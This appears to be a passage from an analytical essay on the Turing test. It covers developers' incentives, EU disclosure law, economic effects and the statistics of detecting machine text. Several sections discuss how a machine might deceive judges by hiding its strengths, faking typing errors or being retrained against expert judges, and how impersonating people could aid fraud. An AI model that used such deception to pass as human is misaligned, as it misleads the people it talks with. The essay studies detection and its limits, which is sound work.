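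A tell that developers could remove may still last for years if they have no reason to remove it. Sempere does not discuss developers' motives, but his argument depends on them, because a determined effort to remove every tell could lead to AI passing the test sooner.

Some tells result from deliberate training. A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people, so at this stage it will readily write as if it were a person. Developers then train it on examples of how an assistant should reply, and reward the replies that human or automated raters prefer. During this later training, they commonly teach it to identify itself as an AI when a user asks. A judge could therefore detect such an assistant in its ordinary form by asking whether it was a machine. But the answer would only reveal how its developers had chosen to train it, and an instruction to play a human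 character can often override the habit.

Other tells come from qualities that customers want. To pass, a machine would have to type at human speed, claim ignorance of most subjects and make some arithmetic mistakes, as Turing expected. Those features would make accounting software worse. A developer could add them for a test and leave them out of the commercial version, but that would be a separate project with its own costs.

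Companion apps, video games and fraud all gain from close imitation of humans. Natural phrasing appeals to a much wider range of customers, which gives developers a reason to remove stilted language. They have less reason to remove the last few signs of a machine, because people who enjoy chatting with a companion app don't spend two hours trying to expose it, as an expert judge would. Developers' incentives therefore favour a machine that could pass a casual test well before one that could pass an adversarial test.

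### Disclosure under European law

European Union law now restricts undisclosed imitation. Under Article 50 of the AI Act, companies that provide AI systems for direct contact with people must design them so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission's *Article 50* makes an exception where this would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". It also exempts systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crimes, unless the public uses them to report one.

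The same article requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can identify them as artificial, which in effect makes the watermarks on Sempere's list a legal duty. Source code and very short strings of text are exempt. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market have until 2 December to add the marks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

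The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state aims that include reducing impersonation, deception and fraud. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

The disclosure duty extends to AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Lexgo's *AI & Transparency series*, a legal commentary, explains that an agent must identify itself as an AI wherever its provider can reasonably foresee contact with people, including people who represent a company. An agent that negotiated with thousands of suppliers could therefore change how an industry buys materials while telling every supplier that it is an AI.

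These rules make undetectable AI less profitable, but they do not require a machine's conversation to sound artificial. A company could meet the disclosure duty with a clear notice above the chat window, even if the replies themselves read as human. The organisers of a Turing test would remove the notice. The marks might be harder to remove, but a judge would need suitable software to read them, and a developer might leave them out of a version built only for research.

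Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act*, a commentary on the draft guidelines, describes an exception for scientific research that does not cover systems also put into service outside research. On that reading, a laboratory could probably build an undisclosed imitator for a test but could not sell the same system to the European public. The law therefore removes one commercial reason to build a machine that can pass, though scientific curiosity and prizes remain possible reasons.

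### What if someone paid for a pass?

A serious objection to the idea that useful AI could arrive long before AI that can pass an adversarial Turing test is that imitating a person is itself cognitive work. Actors, novelists and undercover police officers all do versions of it for a living. If AI could do most of the cognitive work that people do, it would be strange if it still couldn't do this decades later. Somebody might also fund an AI that can pass in order to win a bet or a prize, and AI could do much of the engineering.

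Turing's 1950 paper offers some support for this view. Turing argued that a digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and the right program can mimic any "discrete-state machine", meaning one that moves in distinct steps from one definite state to another, so well that an interrogator could not tell the two apart. To imitate a person this way, a programmer would need a complete table of the person's states and responses, which nobody has. Turing also pointed out that the computer would need a new program for each machine it mimicked, so someone would have to write that program even if the table were available.

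A real team would have to learn from examples. It might record people chatting under test conditions, train a model to imitate them, have expert judges question it, and then retrain it to remove each tell they found. The judges' time could be a large part of the cost. A thousand two-hour games would take 2,000 hours, which is about a year's work for one expert or a week's work for 50. That would not be expensive for a company whose systems were transforming the economy. More rounds would cost more, and experts might keep finding new tells, so two years is only a guess at how long the project would take.

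The objection is most convincing if the transformation comes from general systems that can already converse, write and plan. It is less convincing if the transformation comes from specialised systems that design drugs or run factories, since these might be unable to hold an everyday conversation. Even a general system that did most cognitive work might find imitation unusually hard, because human judges have a lifetime of practice at recognising other people.

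Some invented dates show what the objection would change. Suppose that AI starts to transform the economy in 2031 and can do most cognitive work by then, but an expert judge can still expose it within an hour. If nobody pays for a better imitator, the remaining tells might disappear only as a by-product of other improvements, with the first pass in 2046. The gap would then be −15 years. If a foundation instead offers a large prize in 2031 and the winning team needs two years, the first pass comes in 2033 and the gap is −2 years. A faster team could bring the gap closer to zero but could not make it positive, because it would start with a system that was already transforming the economy.

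A pass could come before the transformation only if the team started earlier. Suppose the same system already existed in 2028 and businesses needed three years to reorganise around it. A team that began work in 2028 and took two years would pass in 2030, a year before the transformation. The objection therefore implies a limit on how long a pass can lag behind transformative effects, but a pass comes first only if the economy takes longer to adapt to a capable system than engineers take to turn it into an imitator.

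## The case that a machine could pass and change little

A machine could pass the test well before AI has transformative effects, because the economy might take far longer than three years to reorganise around a capable system, or because a machine that can pass might not be much use to businesses. The commenter aogara raised this possibility in a reply to Samotsvety's 2023 forecast, accepting Sempere's point but saying that the opposite could also happen.

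According to aogara, a system that passes might cost too much to replace human labour, or regulation might keep it out of use. It might also pose little danger to humanity because it is not goal-directed, has no harmful goals or cannot overpower people. A machine that only responds to what a judge types could pass, although steering the judge's impressions for two hours is arguably a kind of goal.

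A machine could pass and still be too expensive for ordinary work, because neither the Long Bet nor the Metaculus definition limits cost. Suppose that a machine costs $1,000 an hour to run. The Long Bet's minimum of three trials would take 18 machine-hours and cost $18,000, slightly less than the stake. No call centre would pay that rate to replace someone who earns $20 an hour. But the price of running AI at a given level of ability has tended to fall quickly, so cost alone would more plausibly delay the effects by a few years than by decades.

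### Abilities that a conversation leaves out

A two-hour text test covers a small part of what people do for a living. The table shows how much a judge could learn from it about various abilities.

| How well the test samples it | Ability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Everyday knowledge and common sense | Almost any question can draw on them |
| Well | Consistency over two hours | The judge can return to earlier answers |
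| Well | Humour, tone and reading other people's intentions | They affect most replies |
| Poorly | Specialist knowledge | A machine that has it may need to hide it |
| Poorly | Planning | The judge reads the plan but never sees anyone carry it out |
| Poorly | Learning new skills | The judge has time to teach a small game but not a trade |
| Poorly | Original ideas | Few new ideas can prove their worth in two hours |
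| Not at all | Projects that last for weeks | The session ends too soon |
| Not at all | Reliability over thousands of repetitions | The judge sees perhaps a hundred replies |
| Not at all | Physical work | The participants only type |
| Not at all | Ability above the foils' level | Showing it would be a tell |

A judge can miss mistakes that are rare but serious. Suppose a machine makes a disastrous mistake in one reply out of 1,000. If it replies once a minute for two hours, it has an 89 per cent chance of making no such mistake, so most judges would never see one. A company that used the same machine to answer 100,000 customers a month would see about 100. It might have to pay people to check every reply, which could cost as much as having them write the replies.

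Employers hire people after interviews that sample very little of the job. This works fairly well because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can talk sensibly for two hours about running a building project has probably worked on one, and can certainly remember what happened last week. Dennett's test for great cities relies on a similar regularity, since anyone who knows how cities grow can infer a good deal about a city from the fact that it has an orchestra. A machine's abilities need not go together in the same way as a person's, and nobody knows nearly as much about which abilities accompany good conversation in a machine.

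The last row of the table may matter less than it seems. The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford asked in *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995) why anyone would want a machine that could pass, given that "there is no shortage of humans". They noted one common answer, that a human-level machine with a better processor and more memory would be superhuman. A better answer may be that copies would be cheap. If a machine could do an ordinary office job, never slept and cost a dollar an hour, companies could in effect add millions of workers, even if none were brilliant. But each copy would have to do the job reliably for months, and passing the test would not show that it could.

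### Decades between invention and effect

Even a machine with every ability in the table might change little for a long time. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades.

Their later guide to *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from invention to effect into four stages:

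1. Researchers develop a new capability.
2. Companies turn it into useful products.
3. People learn to use the products and change their habits.
4. Organisations, laws and institutions adapt.

Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models do little to speed up the last one. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of failing to modernise. They also warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 per cent of users chose them on any given day.

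Electricity shows why the later stages can take so long. Many factories at first replaced a central steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and gained little. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, which let them rearrange the factory around the flow of work. American manufacturing productivity rose sharply in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations. In its magazine, the IMF (2025) similarly described AI's contribution to productivity as modest so far and expected its full use to require new kinds of organisation.

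In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if a company announced AGI, by any definition, businesses and governments would have no reason to act on the announcement. They point out that whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people. A Turing test interview therefore could not settle the question. Some gains may also cancel out. If lawyers on both sides of a dispute use AI to write more and better arguments, both may work harder without reaching a fairer result.

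However, slow diffusion alone does not put the pass before the transformation. It delays the effects of useful AI, and AI can be useful long before it can pass. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect people to feel transformative effects long before AI is fully humanlike, because its abilities are so uneven. Suppose AI was already good enough in 2025 to transform the economy eventually, and diffusion takes 30 years, so the transformation comes in 2055. The gap would be 20 years if the first pass came in 2035, but −5 years if it came in 2060. The argument therefore supports a long positive gap only if the pass comes early.

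### Could AI shorten the delay?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the pace of change will depend on the most aggressive adopters, not the most cautious. Its main example is the AI companies. They are lightly regulated and skilled at using AI, and little stops them from using a new model for AI research the day it is ready. If that research produced far more capable systems, those systems could help overcome the remaining obstacles, including by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape.

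Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, similarly claimed in *Import AI 458* (2026) that it might soon be possible to build an AI that could develop its own successor, and that the resulting cycle of improvement would "utterly transform the economy". *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

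The two camps also disagreed about how fast AI was already spreading. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 per cent reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. The questions differ, so both figures could be right. Members of both camps later co-wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which they still disagreed about whether progress would accelerate rapidly once AI automated AI research.

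Automated research would clearly speed up the first of the four stages. AI that can write software and teach people to use it would also help with the second and third. It is less clear how AI would quickly change medical licensing or planning law, or shorten a five-year clinical trial to one year. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improving AI would remove such obstacles, though they admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

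A pass would do little to settle the matter, because two hours of conversation would not show whether a machine could do AI research. It might, however, be evidence of how easily companies could adopt AI. The AI Futures Project argues that AI spreads easily because people can consult it as they would a junior colleague. If a machine could take over a remote worker's inbox and instructions without anyone noticing, a company might not need to reorganise much. Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" of such drop-in replacements, and a machine that passed could be one only if it also had the abilities the test does not measure.

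### Credulous judges and deceptive machines

A pass might also change little because it was easier to achieve than it looked. People readily attribute understanding to a program that produces a few apt phrases, a tendency known as the ELIZA effect. ELIZA's creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, recalled that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. If a program this simple can have that effect, a pass may depend more on the judge's readiness to see understanding than on the machine's abilities.

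The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used the history of chess to raise this worry in *The Turing Test and Our Shifting Conceptions of Intelligence*, a 2024 essay in *Science*. Machines came to play chess at the highest level without the general intelligence that many people had thought it required. Mitchell argues that fluent conversation is no more conclusive as evidence of general intelligence. She also told *Communications of the ACM* that people had taken the whole idea of the Turing test too literally.

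Hayes and Ford thought the test was a badly designed experiment, because success means finding no difference between two things. If a judge fails to tell a machine from a person, either the machine is as good as a person or the judge did not ask the right questions, and the result does not show which. They also thought such a test could measure only complete success, but organisers can report how often a machine fools the judges or how long it lasts before they catch it.

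Hayes and Ford also complained that the test requires the wrong skill. In a three-player game, the machine has to persuade the judge that a real person is the machine, and hide any inhuman talents. One Loebner Prize winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose, then backspaced and corrected it at human typing speed. Hayes and Ford concluded that researchers who tried to pass the test would build "an artificial con artist". Aiming directly at the test makes the problem worse, because developers can improve the score without improving what it is meant to measure. For this reason, *The flawed Turing test* predicts that the first machine to pass will not be intelligent.

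Hayes and Ford wrote that "a truly human-like program would be nearly useless". This was easier to believe in 1995, when the successful programs were specialised ones such as expert systems. Customers now pay for conversation itself, but they want help from a chatbot and gain nothing from its ability to fake a typing error.

The sceptics have some historical support, since Pantsar (2025) observes in *Intelligence is not deception* that reports of programs passing the Turing test have so far had relatively little effect. But those programs did not pass a long, informed, adversarial test, so their lack of influence is weak evidence of what would follow a pass under stricter rules.

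### How far expert judges answer the charge

Credulity is most worrying when casual judges give a separate verdict on each participant. It is less worrying when they must choose between a machine and a human foil, because a judge who is generous to both still has to say which seems more human. Experience also helps judges. Hayes and Ford report that judges in the Loebner competition instantly recognised many programs by the first reply that sounded like ELIZA. An expert with two hours could do much more, including asking the kind of subcognitive questions French proposed.

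The first Loebner competition shows that a test's rules matter as much as its judges. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1993) argued that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. One rule limited each conversation to a single topic, which removed much of the unpredictability that makes open questioning informative.

A human foil's expertise can also mislead judges. Some Loebner judges rated a woman as a machine because she wrote long, polished paragraphs of information. As machines take over more tasks, judges may regard more human abilities as mechanical. Organisers could check for such errors by including an older system that expert judges should catch. If the judges correctly identified the older system and the human foils but not the new machine, carelessness would be unlikely to explain the pass.

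Using better judges does not resolve the complaint about deception and may even strengthen it, because a machine must hide more from an expert. In *The Turing Test Is Not A Trick* (1992), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad rejected the idea that the test is a deception and defended indistinguishability from a person as a scientific criterion. On that view, a machine should pass because it has the same abilities as a person. An expert judge can make those abilities harder to fake, but cannot easily tell whether a machine that passes is hiding others.

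### What a pass would change

Passing a long adversarial test would at least show that a machine can stand in for a person in typed conversation, even with someone who suspects it is a machine. Cameron Jones, who has run Turing test experiments, told Communications of the ACM that the test could help check whether people are comfortable with how a customer-service chatbot interacts with them. He called the ability involved flexible social intelligence, and was unsure whether the test could identify anything more general.

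The jobs most directly exposed would be those that consist mostly of conversation and where customers want it to feel human, such as online companionship and some kinds of tutoring, counselling and sales. Many customers would still want to be sure they were talking to a person, and European law gives them a right to be told when they are talking to a machine.

A machine doesn't need to pass an adversarial Turing test to persuade people, and one that passes might not be especially persuasive. But people may trust someone they take for a neighbour or a fellow patient more than they trust an advertisement. A campaign that could run thousands of such characters, each able to keep its story consistent through hours of questions, could do what previously required thousands of people.

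Most fraud requires far less than the ability to pass an adversarial test, because the victims are not experts and do not know that they are being tested. A machine that can fool a casual judge for five minutes can already do a great deal of harm. A machine that could pass would add to the danger because even suspicious people could not detect it by questioning it in text. An employer could question a remote applicant this way for two hours and still not know whether the applicant was real. The employer would need another check, such as a meeting in person.

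## How long machines could stay detectable

An employer who cannot identify a machine after two hours of questions might still do so after two weeks, or by running the transcript through a detection program. How soon a machine passes therefore depends on how much machines still differ from people and how much conversation the judge gets. Although nobody can calculate when the differences will disappear, we can calculate how much conversation a judge needs to detect a difference of a given size.

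### Telling two sources apart

Suppose a judge asks about Portuguese inheritance tax, and a hidden participant can give only three kinds of reply, with these invented probabilities.

| Reply | Person | Machine | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No idea" | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| A vague guess | 20% | 30% | 10 points |
| An accurate answer | 10% | 30% | 20 points |

A judge who sees only this one reply does best by answering "person" after "no idea" and "machine" after anything else. This rule is wrong for 30% of people and 40% of machines, or 35% on average if the two are equally likely. A cleverer judge could not do better, because people and machines both give all three replies.

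Statisticians call the distance between the two columns the total variation distance, or TV. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, defines it as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources give to any event. Here the event is "no idea", and TV is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Adding up all the differences and halving the total gives the same answer. If M(x) and H(x) are the probabilities that a machine and a human produce the text x, and E is any set of texts, then

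TV(M, H) = max over E of |M(E) − H(E)| = ½ Σ |M(x) − H(x)|.

TV is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. The lowest possible error rate for a judge who is equally likely to face either source is ½(1 − TV), which is 35% in the example. Schnell (2026) points out in *Who Wrote This?* that better software can bring a detector closer to this limit but cannot beat it. Getting past the limit requires different evidence, or more of it.

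### Two theorems

Detectors usually produce a score instead of a verdict, and researchers often grade them by a number called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a random machine text than to a random human one, so guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect detection has an AUROC of 1. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for any detector

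AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2.

The proof follows from the definition of TV. At any threshold, the share of machine texts a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV, and averaging this limit over all thresholds gives the formula. If TV is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.68. Catching 90% of machine texts while wrongly flagging 1% of human texts requires a TV of at least 0.89.

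Suppose a game has one machine and one foil, and the judge names whichever one scores higher as the machine. AUROC is then the judge's chance of being right. The bound implies that the machine's win rate is at least (1 − TV)²/2, even against a perfect judge. That is 32% if TV is 0.2 and 12.5% if TV is 0.5.

Sadasivan and colleagues predict that machines will become harder to detect, but this doesn't follow from the theorem alone. It also requires their assumption that more advanced models will have a smaller total variation distance from human text. They found this pattern in small networks that learnt an artificial language, and in four sizes of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Because there are far too many possible texts to count, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared only the order of the groups, which discards most of what a judge would notice.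 GPT-2 also learnt only to predict text. Developers now train models further to behave as assistants, which can make their writing less like a human's.

A month later, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) gave a more hopeful answer in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They considered a detector that sees several independent texts from the same source, such as many posts from one social media account. As the number of texts grows, the TV between the collections a machine might write and those a human might write approaches 1 exponentially fast. Any fixed difference between the two sources therefore becomes detectable with enough texts. Their theorem shows that the number required grows as 1/δ², where δ is the TV for a single text, so halving δ quadruples the number of texts. In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its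 AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97.

The two results are compatible because the TV in the first theorem depends on how much text the detector sees. It might be 0.05 for a single reply, which makes detection almost hopeless, but 0.9 for a two-hour conversation with the same machine. Sadasivan and colleagues show how well a judge can do at a given TV, and Chakraborty and colleagues show how TV grows as the judge sees more text. In a two-hour Turing test, a judge can reliably detect the machine only if the difference in each reply is large enough to add up to a high TV before time runs out.

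### How many replies a judge needs

Suppose a tell, such as a favourite turn of phrase or a habit of ending with a question, appears in 12% of a machine's replies and 8% of a person's. The total variation distance (TV) for a single reply is 0.04, so a judge who sees only one reply will be wrong at least 48% of the time.

In 600 replies, the judge can expect to see the tell 72 times from a machine and 48 times from a person. Actual counts vary by chance, but a judge who says "machine" when the count is 59 or more will misjudge about 5% of people and about 5% of machines. At one reply a minute, 600 replies take ten hours.

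A judge who can watch for ten such independent tells at once gets ten times as much evidence from each reply and so needs only about 60 replies.

| Replies | Error with one tell | Error with ten independent tells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 42% |
| 8 | 42% | 27% |
| 60 | 30% | 5% |
| 120 | 23% | 1% |
| 600 | 5% | About one in ten million |

A brief chat has eight replies, and a two-hour test has 120 at one a minute. With ten tells, the same machine would therefore fool an ideal judge in about a quarter of brief chats but hardly ever in a two-hour test.

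Fifteen judges who had brief chats with the machine would have 120 replies between them. Pooling their counts would again give an error of about 1%. A majority vote among the 15 would be wrong only about 3% of the time, though each judge alone is wrong 27% of the time. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) argues that Turing's test is statistical in this sense because he wanted repeated games before a whole jury. It also argues that failing a single game shows nothing.

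Small improvements in the machine can undo much of this. If developers narrowed each gap from four percentage points to one, say 10.5% against 9.5%, the error after two hours would rise back to about 28%, and the judge would need about 32 hours to reduce it to 1% again. In a trial with five foils, perfect judges would pick out this machine about half the time, a borderline pass under the Metaculus rule. A machine could therefore pass a long adversarial test even if ten real differences remained.

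A judge needs far fewer replies when machines have a tell that people never show. If the tell appears in 4% of machine replies and no human ones, the TV for a single reply is still 0.04, but 74 replies are enough to catch 95% of machines without misclassifying any people. The 1/δ² rule therefore describes the worst case, and fewer replies can be enough. The value of such tells also explains why judges give more weight to one bizarre mistake than to many slight oddities of style.

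### When the assumptions fail

The example assumes that the tells are independent, but real ones often have a common cause. Long sentences, formal vocabulary and perfect punctuation may all come from a habit of writing like an essayist, which many people have too. If each pair of tells had a correlation of just 0.1, the judge would need about 114 replies instead of 60. If the ten tells always appeared together, they would be no more useful than one, and the judge would again need 600. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that dependence between texts also raises the number a detector needs, though detection remains possible with enough texts.

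The judge must also know how often people and machines show each tell. A judge who wrongly believed that a tell was more common in people would become more confident in the wrong answer with every reply. Schnell notes that human writing has no single distribution, since a novelist, a schoolchild and a scientist working in a second language all write differently. He cites a 2023 experiment in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written. A later study reported near-perfect results and no such bias with detectors built specifically for essays from one graduate admissions test.

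Differences between people can even set a minimum for the judge's error rate. An average of 8% might mean that half of all people show the tell 4% of the time and half show it 12% of the time, as often as the machine. The foil would then be indistinguishable from the machine in half of the games, so the judge would be wrong in at least 25% of games however long they lasted. The theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues does not rule this out, because it assumes independent samples from the whole human population, whereas all the replies in a conversation come from one person. A machine only has to resemble one particular person, as Block's programmers planned to do with his Aunt Bertha. However, if it imitated the same person in every game, a judge who had read the earlier transcripts would recognise the imitation.

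Finally, the machine in the example does not adapt. If its developers learnt which tells the judges were counting and matched the human rates, those tells would no longer distinguish it from a human, however many replies the judges read. The judges would need to find new tells and redo the calculation using whatever differences remained.

Judges in a Turing test have an advantage over other people because they know how many machines to expect. Schnell considers a detector that flags 95% of machine texts and 5% of human ones. If half of the texts come from machines, 95% of its accusations are correct. If only 1% do, the figure falls to about 16%, because false alarms from the many human texts far outnumber correct detections from the few machine texts. Machines could therefore remain easy to detect in a Turing test while most accusations in ordinary life were wrong.

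### Three kinds of tell

How long machines stay detectable depends on which differences from humans reveal them. Some differences are weaknesses, such as losing track of details in a conversation or misunderstanding a joke. Others are abilities beyond the human range, such as explaining foreign tax law in four seconds or knowing thirty languages. The rest have nothing to do with ability, including stock phrases, watermarks and the lack of a personal history that anyone could check.

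Better models have fewer missing abilities, almost by definition. The argument that the test measures general ability relies on this part of the problem.

Progress in AI also gives machines abilities beyond the human range. *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) places the Turing test among tasks with a "ceiling", where human performance is the goal and cannot be exceeded. A chess program can keep improving after it beats the world champion, but a machine in a Turing test gains nothing from outperforming the human it is compared with, and loses if the judge notices. A machine that doesn't try to hide its strengths could therefore become easier to identify as it improves, even as it makes fewer mistakes.

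Hiding strengths is harder than answering less well, because the machine needs a detailed picture of what one particular person would know. A machine that claims to be a retired nurse should know about drips and ward rotas, be hazy about French grammar and know nothing of Portuguese tax, and it should keep this up for two hours. More capable models will have more strengths to hide, but they should also be better at working out what such a person would know. Somebody still has to instruct or train them to hide their strengths.

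Signs of a machine that are unrelated to its ability can persist however capable it becomes. Developers can watermark even the most capable model, and Sadasivan and colleagues accept that their bound may then be close to 1, because a watermark can greatly increase the TV between the model's text and human text. Schnell adds signed records of how a text was produced, which leave the words unchanged but give the checker other evidence. A judge might also ask which school a participant attended and call the school. How long these signs last depends on developers, legislators and test organisers. The Long Bet, for instance, lets every participant invent a life story, so an unverifiable past does not distinguish the machine from the humans.

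A machine might give odd answers to French's questions about dry leaves and invented names because it has not absorbed enough human experience, in which case it lacks an ability that further training may supply. If its answers are odd because it has no body, the oddity could last much longer without making the machine worse at most work.

A forecaster who followed only the falling number of mistakes would therefore probably predict too early a date for a machine to pass. The trend provides a good deal of evidence about missing abilities, but very little about when anyone will try to hide the strengths and remove the marks that reveal a machine.

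### Will detection always be possible?

Sempere's "always" was a guess about people's ingenuity. Antoni Diller tried to prove a similar claim in *Detecting Androids*, a 1999 essay for the magazine *Philosophy Now*. He argued that people could never design and build an android whose behaviour was indistinguishable from a human's, even if they solved all the engineering problems.

Diller starts from the premise that all scientific theories are false. Past theories have turned out to be false, and scientists keep improving the current ones, so he infers that these are not exactly true either. An android's designers must build some theory of human behaviour into it. Since that theory is false, people must sometimes do something it rules out. The android cannot do the same, because the theory produces its behaviour, so an observer can tell it apart from a person.

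Diller's example is a theory on which people feel anxious about an event when they firmly believe it must go well. An android built on this theory will tremble and sweat before every job interview it believes it must pass, while a person with the same belief may feel only mild apprehension. Diller compares the android to a clockwork model of the solar system based on Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy. Observations of the real planets contradict Ptolemy, but no observation of the model could.

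The argument fits language models poorly, because they learn patterns from what people have written, and nobody writes a theory of anxiety into them. Diller could reply that a trained model is itself a kind of theory of human text, and almost certainly an imperfect one. That seems right, and it makes TV greater than zero. Together with the theorem of Chakraborty and colleagues, this suggests that a judge with unlimited time could always detect a fixed machine, unless some people share the trait that sets it apart.

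But a false theory can be very nearly right. Diller himself mentions that Newton's mechanics, though false, was good enough to take rockets to the Moon. If a machine showed a tell in 10.05% of replies and a person in 9.95%, a judge relying on that tell would need about a million replies to have only a 5% chance of mistaking either one for the other. At one reply a minute, that would take almost two years without a break, so the machine would still pass every two-hour test despite being detectable in principle.

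The interview example also has a gap. Some people do tremble before every interview, so an observer who saw the android tremble could not tell it from a nervous person. To expose it, the observer would need to find behaviour that no human shows, or compare many androids with many people. Diller shows at most that androids and humans would differ as groups, not that a judge could identify any particular android.

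*Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) claims the opposite, that detection has an inherent limit because the output of AI systems is converging on human writing. As the two distributions approach each other, every detector's performance falls towards chance. The mathematics is sound, but the convergence is an assumption, and developers who want a fast, knowledgeable and clearly labelled assistant have little reason to bring it about. The theorems don't determine how large the gap will be in any given year, so they don't show that machines will always be detectable or that they will soon be undetectable.

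### Ordinary judges, experts and classifiers

The theorems describe the best possible detector, and no real judge is that good. Helm, Priebe and Yang (2023), in *A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models*, therefore define a machine's detectability relative to a context, which includes the kind of content, the humans it is compared with and the detectors allowed. They call a machine τ-undetectable if the best allowed detector cuts the error rate of guessing by no more than a fraction τ. If guessing is wrong half the time, a machine is 0.05-undetectable when the best detector is wrong at least 47.5% of the time. A machine that meets this standard with casual judges might fall far short of it with experts.

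An ordinary person reading 600 replies probably wouldn't notice that a phrase appeared 72 times instead of 48. People rely on a few striking impressions, and they may have wrong ideas about what machines do. They are better at noticing rare blunders, such as a participant forgetting that they have a dog, and these are also the signs that take the fewest replies to identify a machine.

Experts know more of the tells and know better how common they are in people. They can also avoid questions that current machines answer as people do. But they read at human speed and cannot count hundreds of features as they read. Hernández-Orallo expects training to improve human judges only up to a plateau set by their mental resources and motivation, and suggests machine judges could do better. He points out that software already outperforms people at inferring personality from social media.

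A trained classifier can use slight differences in punctuation or word order that no expert would look for, and it can combine thousands of these weak tells, weighting each appropriately. But it needs many labelled examples from machines and people similar to those it will judge, and it may fail when a new model comes out. Most classifiers also work on finished text, so they cannot follow up a suspicious answer. Helm and colleagues restate a basic result that a detector working from a summary of the evidence can never beat the best detector that sees all of it. A classifier that measures only how predictable the words are could therefore miss a contradiction obvious to a human reader.

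Machines will probably fool ordinary people first, then experts, and classifiers last. This order may not hold, because a classifier trained on older models might do worse than an expert who has spent a few hours with a new one. A machine could pass the long, informed, adversarial test while a program could still identify it from the transcripts. Letting experts use such a program during the test would make passing considerably harder.

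### What a good question adds

In a conversation, the judge can try to provoke tells instead of waiting for them to appear. Suppose a well-chosen question makes a machine show the tell 60% of the time and a person only 20% of the time, compared with 12% and 8% in ordinary chat. About 14 such questions would then give the judge as much evidence as 600 ordinary replies.

Schnell puts this in the language of total variation. A questioning strategy is a rule for choosing the next question from everything said so far. Each strategy π produces one distribution of transcripts for people and another for machines, and the judge wants the strategy that makes them differ most. The lowest possible error is then

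½(1 − max over π of TV(M_π, H_π)).

A judge who is free to adapt can still use a fixed list of questions, so this freedom cannot make the best possible test worse, and often makes it better. A judge who notices that a participant is vague about dates can spend the next ten minutes on dates, whereas a fixed list would move on to another topic. Hernández-Orallo compares this with computerised exams that choose each question based on the previous answers and so reach an accurate score sooner.

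The foil in an adversarial test also helps the judge by volunteering whatever she thinks a machine would get wrong, which makes the human transcripts less like the machine's. The same machine is therefore easier to detect beside a foil who wants it to lose than beside one who is just chatting. Essay detectors can't question the writer and have no foil to help them, so their results may understate what a skilled judge can do in a test, even if the detectors are better at counting features of the text.

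### New judges

Retraining a machine against a panel of experts resembles training a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one program produces imitations, another tries to tell them from real examples, and both learn from their successes and failures. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (2017) shows that this training can appear successful even when the distribution of the imitations is still far from that of the real data by standard measures.

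This is because total variation is the largest difference in probability over all possible events, while a particular judge checks only some of them. Training can reduce the differences on the events the judge checks to almost nothing and leave the others as large as before. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about restricted judges in general, that a small measured distance may mean either that the match is close or that the judges are too weak to detect the difference.

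Suppose ten experts help train a machine until none of them can catch it. An eleventh expert then asks about something the others never thought of, where the machine still shows a tell in 60% of its answers and people do in only 20% of theirs. After fourteen such questions, she has probably identified the machine. Her advantage would be smaller if she had learnt to judge from the same manuals as the other ten, or if the developers had used so many different judges that few tells were left for her to find.

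Organisers of a serious test would want judges who had no part in the machine's training. They might also publish the transcripts and repeat the test later. Experts could study the transcripts for tells that the first judges had missed, so a machine that passed the first test might fail the second even if it had not changed.

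## What Turing test experiments have found

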